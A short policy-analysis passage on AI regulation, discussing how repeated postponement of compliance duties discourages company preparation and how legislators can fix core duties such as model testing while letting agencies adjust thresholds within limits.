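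If a duty is easy to postpone, companies may not prepare for it, which can make postponement necessary. If preparing for a new duty costs a company $1 million, and being unprepared when it begins costs $1.5 million, preparing is worthwhile only if the chance that the duty begins on time is above two-thirds (assuming the preparation is wasted otherwise). After one postponement, companies may think the chance is lower and decide to wait. Their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for postponing again. The EU could face this problem as December 2027 approaches, because companies that prepared for the original date have already learned that waiting would have been cheaper.

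Officials who can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it just as quickly. A government that can lower a reporting threshold overnight to deal with a new danger can also raise it to help a company it favours. In the theory of the narrow corridor, that discretion adds to the power of whoever controls the state.

Legislators can reduce these costs by making some parts of a law harder to change than others. A statute could fix the duty to test dangerous models and the right of outsiders to check the results, and let an agency adjust the technical threshold once a year within set limits. Emergency changes could expire after 90 days unless the legislature renewed them. Companies would then know which parts of the law might change, and an agency that wanted to abandon the duty would have to ask for a public vote.
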